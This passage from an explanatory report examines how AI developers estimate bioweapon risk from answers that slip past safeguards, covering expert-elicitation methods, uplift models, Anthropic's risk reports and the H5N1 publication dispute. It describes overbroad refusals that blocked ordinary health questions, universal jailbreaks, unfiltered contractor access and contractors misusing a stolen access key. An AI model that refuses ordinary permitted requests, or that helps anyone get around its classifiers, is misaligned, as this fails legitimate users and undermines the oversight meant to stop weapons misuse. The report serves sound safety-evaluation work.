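Companies could get a fuller picture by comparing records, but they would have to share information about what their customers ask, and most of those customers are doing nothing wrong. Steinke points out that organisations holding data on the same people don't need to coordinate if each uses differential privacy, because their privacy guarantees still combine. AI developers have no equivalent guarantee. A developer can test what people collect from its own model and the open literature over a whole project, but it can only estimate what they will add from other developers' models.

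## How do experts' judgements become a threshold and a risk estimate?

No developer can run a trial for every kind of attacker, leak and rival model, so experts have to judge the cases that haven't been tested. Both the usefulness threshold and any estimate of the remaining risk depend on those judgements.

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, from Redwood Research (an AI safety research organisation), the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is a plan for combining those judgements with test results. It was published in May 2025 and written for a hypothetical developer. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains why such a plan is needed. A developer can measure how well its safeguards work, but it can't base decisions on that measurement until it knows what result corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.

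### From testers' hours to expected harm

Threat-model experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask over a whole project. Testers then try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant, in any order. The developer plots how many requests each tester has got answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

Real account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them.

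To find out whether that much effort would put attackers off, the developer uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It covers three situations: no assistant, an unguarded assistant and a guarded one. In each,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, including those who soon give up. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with none. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded one, evidently by mistake.)

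Safeguards reduce risk in this model by slowing people down:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a person makes per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards r times. A person with the guarded assistant reaches the same chance of success as one with the unguarded assistant, but E(r) later.

In Clymer and colleagues' illustrative example, a novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt lasts more than two weeks. Experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day, or 42 requests over two weeks. A novice with the guarded assistant needs 14 days plus E(42) to reach the same chance of success that a novice with the unguarded assistant reaches in 14 days. If nearly everyone would have given up by then, the safeguards have removed most of the risk, even though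 every answer was obtainable.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because people need time to complete their attempts. The hypothetical developer allows itself one month to respond, which leaves two months to spare. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say that responding in a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

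Most of the inputs are opinion:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts' judgement |
| How long people persist | Experts' judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Experts' judgement, using results of capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Experts' judgement, using results of capability tests |
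| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Testers' results, adjusted and extrapolated |

The final risk estimate is multiplied by both the number of attempts and the damage, so if experts overestimate either by a factor of ten, the estimate is ten times too high. But both factors cancel out when the developer divides the risk with safeguards by the risk without them. The model is therefore more useful for estimating what share of the risk the safeguards remove than for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

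Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false", but think a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, which leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant makes it look feasible. They list only "expert assessment" as evidence for several steps of the safety case, including the claim that the model's inputs are cautious.

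The answers testers get are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded answer, and testers move on once a score reaches a pass mark. The formula then counts fulfilled requests, so an answer just short of the pass mark seems to add nothing to the estimated risk, however useful it might be. A developer can't use the result as evidence that partial leaks are harmless, because the calculation already treats them as harmless. A lower pass mark would help, but someone would have to decide how low to set it.

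Clymer and colleagues also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, as they could be for a specialist who lacks only one piece of a project.

### Three ways to question a panel

Because so much depends on experts, it matters how a developer questions them. In an ordinary meeting, people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is designed to prevent this. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over one or more further rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

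The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts first research a question and answer it alone. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator, mainly to check whether they understood the question the same way, and give a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates. For each quantity, experts typically give a lower bound, an upper bound, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds, which makes uncertainty harder to hide than if they gave a single number.

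Both methods usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, weights experts by performance instead. Organisers include "seed" questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that there is a 5 per cent chance the truth is below the low value and a 5 per cent chance it is above the high one.

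If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 seed questions should fall below the expert's low value about once, above the high value about once, and in each of the two middle bands about nine times. The calibration score is the probability of seeing a mismatch with this pattern at least as large as the one observed if the expert's stated percentages were right. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1, while an overconfident expert for whom five true answers fall in each of the four bands scores about 0.00014.

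Scoring calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and organisers can set the weight to zero for anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration usually affects the weight more than informativeness does, because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands.

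Even when experts' answers are weighted equally, the way organisers combine them can decide the outcome. Suppose five experts put an annual risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent and the mean is about 1.3 per cent, so a developer with a limit of 1 per cent would pass on the median and fail on the mean. The developer should therefore choose which measure to use before it sees the answers.

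### What biology experts predicted

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, published what it called the largest study yet of expert views on AI and biological weapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

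The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute also asked about another scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent, but at 0.4 per cent if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaks and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

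A developer can't take credit for that whole reduction, because it includes the effect of screening by DNA companies. The experts also assumed that AI companies had adopted safeguards, so their answers are not evidence about how much any particular safeguard lets through.

The panel was badly wrong about timing. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. The institute thinks models had probably reached a second capability on its list.

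Taken literally, this result means the experts should have raised their estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent as soon as they heard about o3, but part of that increase may reflect wider AI progress. Someone asked to imagine a capability they expect in the 2030s may also imagine the more advanced AI that would come with it.

### Checking forecasters against a trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave the institute a rare chance to check forecasts against a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks.

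| | With the internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew most about the work and were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. But this was only one trial, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

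The two panels also erred in opposite directions. The first underestimated what models could do on a virology test, while the second overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. A developer therefore can't correct for experts' mistakes by raising or lowering all their estimates.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, although models had by then passed the virology test, and the earlier panel had estimated 1.5 per cent if that happened. The panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that experts' estimates of the risk if AI gained an ability are a poor guide to what experts will believe once AI has it.

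The spread of the forecasts matters more than the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or lower and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or higher, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial, judged on 12 questions with known answers, had a median of 0.18 per cent, but their estimates also varied widely. Scoring forecasters this way is similar to Cooke's use of seed questions, though it is doubtful that skill at predicting a laboratory trial carries over to predicting attacks.

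Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of beginners with models succeeded and 5 per cent of those without, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent. They thus expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

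### How small a leak would matter?

Someone can use an estimate like that to set a usefulness threshold by deciding how much extra risk is tolerable and working back to the amount of help that would produce it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides most of the inputs needed. It estimates how many people have the relevant education, how many of them could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how many would get past other defences, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die.

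In his main scenario, AI helps with planning an attack and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, from about 1 to 11 per cent. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. He suggests this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

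Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates; the median increase was from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Righetti also doubled the share of graduates who would try. Clymer and colleagues leave out this effect by fixing the number of attempts.

If expected deaths rose in proportion to the number of newly capable graduates, an increase of just one percentage point would mean about 1,200 more a year. This is a rough guide, since his scenario also includes help with planning. Still, few people would call such an increase harmless, and a trial would be very unlikely to detect it. By the usual approximation, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. Hong and colleagues had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, so their trial could at best detect something like the full ten-point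 rise.

A developer that sets its threshold at the smallest effect its trial can detect may therefore be accepting a large expected harm, though the estimate of that harm could be far too high. Righetti gives a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the annual risk in his scenario, and 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without help from AI. The top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom, so a threshold based on his central estimates could be far too strict or far too lenient.

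### Panels on cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a similar method for cyberattacks, where there is more data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) first linked scores on a cybersecurity test to estimates of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a six-step method. The researchers divide an attack into stages and estimate the chance of success at each, first without AI and then for an attacker whose AI model can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They also estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and combine all these estimates by simulation.

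*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's account of the results, describes a panel of nine cybersecurity experts who used the IDEA protocol in a discussion led by superforecasters. Estimating one scenario this way took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI had language models estimate the other eight.

Murray and colleagues gave a language model five invented expert profiles and averaged the answers. In their tests, the model's estimates closely followed those of one human group but not another. This is an easy way to find out which inputs matter most, but the five profiles share one model's training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people who have worked in different places.

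A commenter on SaferAI's post raised a problem that also affects Clymer and colleagues' model. The commenter argued that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total risk must disagree about how the narrow answers combine. Asking them only the narrow questions would then hide this disagreement, because the organisers chose how to combine the answers. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may picture a different scenario when asked a broad one.

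Both points are reasonable, and a developer can allow for them by asking each expert for the inputs and the total. If an expert's total is ten times what the model calculates from the same expert's inputs, the model or the expert's reasoning is missing something important. Righetti asked his reviewers for the inputs and the total. SaferAI says it would like to do the same but has lacked the time and money.

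*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later Delphi study, had a much larger panel of 272 international experts. Recruiting that many people is easier when they are asked to compare broad categories of risk than when they must judge what a particular leaked answer would let someone do. Many of the study's authors also served on its panel, so its designers and respondents were not fully independent.

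### Few events, shared assumptions and small panels

Experts can't improve their forecasts of epidemics caused by terrorists the way weather forecasters improve theirs, by learning every day whether they were right. Suppose one expert says the annual risk is 0.3 per cent and another says 1.5 per cent. Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.13 to 1. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 190 such years, and the models, safeguards and attackers would have changed long before then.

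Earlier forecasts of terrorism don't help much. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. Nothing that happened in those five years could have shown whether 50 per cent was a good estimate. He also points out that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even when they used similar models.

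A larger panel reduces error only if its members make different mistakes. Biosecurity specialists read the same papers, attend the same workshops and know the same few historical cases. When most of a panel of 68 expects a capability to arrive after 2030 and it already exists, another 68 people from the same circles probably wouldn't help.

Delphi rounds can make this worse, because experts' estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. The forecasters in the laboratory study converged considerably in the second survey, but they had seen both the trial results and each other's predictions, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from the results.

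Estimates also go out of date. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* used a pilot survey from 2025, before Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos. The people surveyed might give different figures now.

Secrecy further limits the size of panels. An expert has to read a leaked answer to judge whether it is useful, and developers have good reasons to show dangerous material to very few people. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer may have to give even its testers safer substitutes for the real questions. If nine experts are a random sample of their field, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the field's median runs from the second-lowest of their answers to the second-highest. Experts disagree so widely about biological risk that this interval could easily include both a negligible risk and an intolerable one.

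Outside reviewers noted that Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 may have depended on a group of about that size. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably didn't reach the threshold for novel weapons. But they were concerned that so much depended on a few people's subjective judgements and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of those judgements, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other risks.

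The reviewers proposed letting an independent assessor see all the confidential data and publish a conclusion. This would show whether someone with no stake in the release interprets the same evidence the same way, though it wouldn't make the panel larger.

### Is a rough number better than none?

Writing about its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic said in 2025 that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics", and that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm were "not currently feasible". A 200-fold spread among forecasters' estimates supports this. A developer that reported a risk of 0.3 per cent without the spread would mislead its readers, and one that wanted a low figure could find respectable experts to supply it.

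SaferAI replies that a threshold without numbers can't be checked. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage. In its account of the results, SaferAI adds that companies can easily reinterpret a threshold stated in words when it becomes inconvenient.

The main precedent for this kind of risk estimate comes from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But while regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures, the study had identified seemingly minor faults as the main source of risk. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such faults. Because the study's assumptions were in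 writing, engineers could dispute them one by one and improve the estimates.

The comparison works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Cybercrime also causes losses every year, so a forecast that AI will multiply those losses by ten can be clearly shown to be wrong. A forecast of a rare epidemic can't be tested that way, at least not in time to be useful.

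But researchers can measure some of the steps in between, such as how many beginners finish a laboratory task, how long testers need to get past a safeguard, and how much a jailbreak improves people's plans. Experts can predict those results before a trial, as the forecasters did for Hong and colleagues, and researchers can then check how far off each prediction was. Developers already use cut-offs for these intermediate steps, such as Anthropic's cut-off of half the detail in an answer given without safeguards. But they rarely publish the reasoning that connects such a cut-off to harm.

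A developer could publish that reasoning without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe. It would state how much improvement in people's success it is willing to ignore, give the full range of its experts' estimates of how that improvement would affect the risk, and say which trial result would change its mind. Outsiders who still thought the threshold was too high could then see the reasoning behind it.

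## How have AI companies made the claim in their published safety reports?

Anthropic first made its argument in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with new filters, and has since repeated and revised it in two risk reports. The claim that what gets past the filters is too incomplete to be useful is one part of that argument. How much the argument relies on this claim depends on how much help an attacker needs.

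### The May 2025 argument

Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the likeliest routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way, not that it had to stop every attempt. Its argument had four premises:

1. A novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months.
2. Only a universal jailbreak that preserves the quality of the answers can supply that much help.
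3. Such jailbreaks will be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.
4. The ones that do appear will degrade the answers at least somewhat.

After consulting specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, Anthropic expected that a novice would need sustained guidance. It admitted that a novice might instead get a detailed plan in a short time and carry it out over months without the model. Anthropic said it had no confident view of how likely that was and "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis.

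Anthropic counts a jailbreak as "publicly available" if someone could find it by searching the web for a word like "jailbreak". It gives reasons for its figure of one day in five to ten but no calculation. Testers had found very few such jailbreaks. The filters covered a narrow range of topics, and legitimate users could apply for an exemption, so few people had a reason to look for a way past them. Anthropic also expected to fix most jailbreaks quickly, though it expected the most sophisticated attacks to take weeks or months. It could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. In one experiment, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent.

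Having only one open day in ten would badly disrupt a project that needs help every few days, but it would matter much less to someone who could ask everything in one afternoon. If open days fell at random, someone who waited a month would have about a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one. Real open days would probably come in runs, which would make some waits longer, but a patient attacker could still wait. The third premise therefore offers little protection if the first is wrong.

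The fourth premise is that what slips past the safeguards is too incomplete to be useful. In the main argument, it is only a "further reduction in risk" on top of the rarity of jailbreaks. The evidence for it came mostly from rubric scores and the small three-group trial, and Anthropic conceded in a footnote that it is often unclear whether the loss of quality is minor.

Anthropic relies more on the claim, but is less confident in it, if short interactions are enough to help someone build a weapon. It says that its classifiers would still block many dangerous requests in that case, and most jailbreaks would still degrade the answers, but it would be harder to be sure how far the safeguards reduced the risk. Anthropic also admits that its protection is weaker against threats that need relatively little guidance, and against routes to a weapon other than the ones it studied. It considered these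 threats less likely and decided that its standard did not require strong assurance against them.

### February 2026

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, kept the argument almost unchanged. In about nine months of experience, no universal jailbreak had become publicly known, which was better than Anthropic had predicted. The companies it pays to search private forums and black markets had found none either, but Anthropic noted that they might not have gotten into the right places.

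Anthropic had done less well at fixing jailbreaks. It had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks it found privately, but more slowly than it had hoped. It had also given less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower and more thorough classifiers look for jailbreaks in past conversations, because the results weren't "actionable enough". As a result, it relied more on outsiders to report jailbreaks. It had raised the top reward in its bounty programme from $26,000 to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part.

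Anthropic also became more cautious about claiming that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. It still wrote that most of them seemed to make the model worse, but it now added each time that this was "based on limited testing".

Anthropic deliberately exempted some users from the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them too. Anthropic was also willing to serve models without the classifiers to any number of authorised US government users with security clearances. It vetted the commercial users and relied on the government's clearance process for the others. For all these users, the argument depends on who they are, because no filter makes the answers rare or incomplete.

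Anthropic rated both the marginal and the absolute risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

Mowshowitz disputes the premise about sustained guidance. He accepts that long interactions probably raise the risk more than single ones, but argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, which one conversation could solve. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments can create a false sense of security when they rely on the importance of tacit knowledge. If written instructions take a novice further than Anthropic expects, the novice may need fewer rounds of advice.

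### When the models could help novices

Anthropic now calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. The letters stand for "chemical and biological".

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help novices with known weapons. It did so even though Opus 4 raised scores in its 2025 planning trial by slightly less than the 2.8-fold increase Anthropic had set as the mark for those protections. By February 2026, Anthropic thought its strongest models might meet the threshold but was highly uncertain. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions and findings, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it by April.

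The table follows both judgements through the documents.

| Date | Model | Able to help novices with known weapons (CB-1)? | Past the threshold for novel weapons (CB-2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Possibly | No |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes, as a working assumption | No, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Yes, as a working assumption | No |
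| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes | No, with some uncertainty |

While Anthropic was unsure whether its models had CB-1 capabilities, it had two reasons to think an answer that got past the safeguards might be harmless. The safeguards might have left the answer too incomplete to be useful, or the model might not have known enough to help. Once Anthropic treated the models as able to help, only the first reason remained.

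Anthropic responded by blocking more. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 a restricted biology question, the system passes it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of questions that triggered fallbacks as "sometimes comically" broad. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. The changes were meant to stop fallbacks on ordinary health and education questions, such as how to interpret a lab result.

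A drop in fallbacks means that tests of the June filters no longer apply to the filters in use, so a developer that relies on such tests has to repeat them after each change. The drop doesn't show that more dangerous information gets through, because most of the questions may have been harmless.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July with the same protections as the older Opus 4.8 because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Opus 5 later drafted a scientist's grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in the case Anthropic described in September.

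### When the judgement on novel weapons became less clear

The argument about sustained guidance was not meant to cover expert teams, which may need only a few answers. Anthropic says its protection is weaker in that situation. This weakness mattered less in February, because Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced group make a novel weapon. The only measure it listed against that threat was to keep testing what its models could do.

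Four months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such groups but still fell short of CB-2. Anthropic had changed the threshold between the two judgements. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the update, and The Next Web quotes both versions of the threshold. The old one covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to say that Mythos 5 fell short.

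The new wording is defensible, because almost any good research tool helps a skilled team, and a threshold that covers all significant help may not pick out the most dangerous models. But the change came just as the models were reaching the old threshold, and "not crossed" means something different in the February judgement than in the June one.

The August report also put numbers on this threat, despite Anthropic's earlier doubts about quantifying such risks. As Mowshowitz reports them, the figures are:

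- a 1 to 10 per cent chance that any one capable group attempts to make such a weapon
- a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 for one group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The reported totals run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. He also distrusts arguments that multiply the probabilities of a few unlikely steps to reach a small number. He adds that even the high estimate would make this a very important risk to contain.

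MCNAIR's review found another weakness in the evidence on Mythos 5.1. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from the Opus 4.8 system card in May 2026. Two more generations of models had appeared since then, which helps explain why the judgement depended so heavily on a few experts.

### Eleven months without the filters

All the evidence about rare and degraded leaks comes from people trying to get past the classifiers. For eleven months, until April 2026, the biological classifiers were off on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. The roughly 50,000 people on those platforms therefore had no biological classifiers to get past. That is about five times as many people as were covered by the commercial exemptions Anthropic had disclosed in February.

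According to The Next Web, the cause was a marker meant for internal use, which turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and the August report says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the novices in the CB-1 threat model. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

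The gap affects nearly every part of the May 2025 argument. No one needed a jailbreak, so the difficulty of finding one offered no protection. The answers also avoided the loss of quality that a jailbreak can cause, though the model's training to refuse may still have prevented some of them. Anthropic could not fix the problem quickly because it did not know about it. In 2025, Anthropic had written that if its classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers, it would treat that period as similar to the release of a universal jailbreak, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare.

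More dangerous requests can get through a small unfiltered route than through a good filter. Suppose a classifier lets through one dangerous request in a thousand, and 1 per cent of dangerous requests arrive by a route with no classifier. Of every 100,000 dangerous requests, 1,000 would arrive by the unfiltered route and about 99 would get past the classifier. If the developer improved the classifier so that it let through a tenth as many, the total would fall only from about 1,100 to 1,010.

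Anthropic replied that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both good and harmful uses.

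This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon, but weaker evidence about anyone who was careful. Anthropic is reassured partly because the conversations were mostly short, which matters only if an attacker needs sustained guidance. People can also ask dozens of questions in dozens of short conversations. The 133 million exchanges on the platforms average about 2,700 per person, and a review that flags conversations one at a time could easily miss a project spread across many of them.

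In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. It reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

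Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its rating for that month from very low to low. It also said that finding this gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry. He writes that if someone told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than used a jailbreak.

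### What outsiders have checked

Some of the best tests of the classifiers come from governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and British government testers continually examine its systems. Mowshowitz noticed in the August report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute finds close to everything an attacker could. If he is right, the number of jailbreaks found in the bounty programme was small as much because of who was looking as because of how many exist.

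Outside reviews have differed in what they covered and what evidence they used. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research, using some of Anthropic's unpublished material. It concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk and criticised the rigour of the analysis. METR did not review the weapons sections. MCNAIR examined a judgement about weapons, but used only public evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so.

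### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows three kinds of argument that safeguards are enough to stop malicious users. OpenAI can argue that these users cannot get the necessary capability from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that it gives access only to people it trusts. The first argument covers leaks that are rare or too degraded to use, since a useless answer does not provide the necessary capability. The second depends on OpenAI acting quickly after a leak.

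OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival also leave some room to argue that the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic has given up that option for chemical and biological misuse.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues proposes to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them by restricting access, monitoring use and training models to refuse. This approach relies mainly on leaks being rare, with monitoring to catch some of those that occur. Shah and colleagues question whether training alone can resist every attack, which makes the access limits and monitoring more important.

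The comparison is uneven because OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out general policies and plans in their documents, while Anthropic defends particular models in its reports. A general policy can allow an argument without showing whether the evidence for a given model supports it. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards as of August 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether the others had no such gaps or had not found them.

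## How has the claim fared in biosecurity?

Biologists have had much the same argument about scientific papers. Anyone can read a published paper, whereas outsiders can't read the leaked answers that AI companies describe as incomplete. In three disputes since 2005, critics warned that a paper could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Defenders replied that the paper left out something essential, that the information was already available, or that publication would do more good than harm.

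### Bird flu

In the autumn of 2011, two teams were waiting to publish experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that is often deadly to people but doesn't spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had sent one to *Nature*. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

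The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out "methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who wanted to do harm. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* quotes the board's chair, Paul Keim, as saying that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous". Berns and Casadevall (2012) explained in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* that the board found the potential harm of full publication to be greater than the benefits.

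The request relied on a version of the claim, because the board assumed that a paper without its methods would be too incomplete to misuse. But flu researchers and health officials might need those methods. The board wanted a way to share the methods with people who had a legitimate need, but none existed. According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, the researchers who had submitted the *Science* paper disagreed with the recommendation but sent in a revised version anyway.

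In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data and answered questions at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, then revised their papers. The WHO favoured publishing both in full. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions, question the authors and hear a classified briefing. It voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

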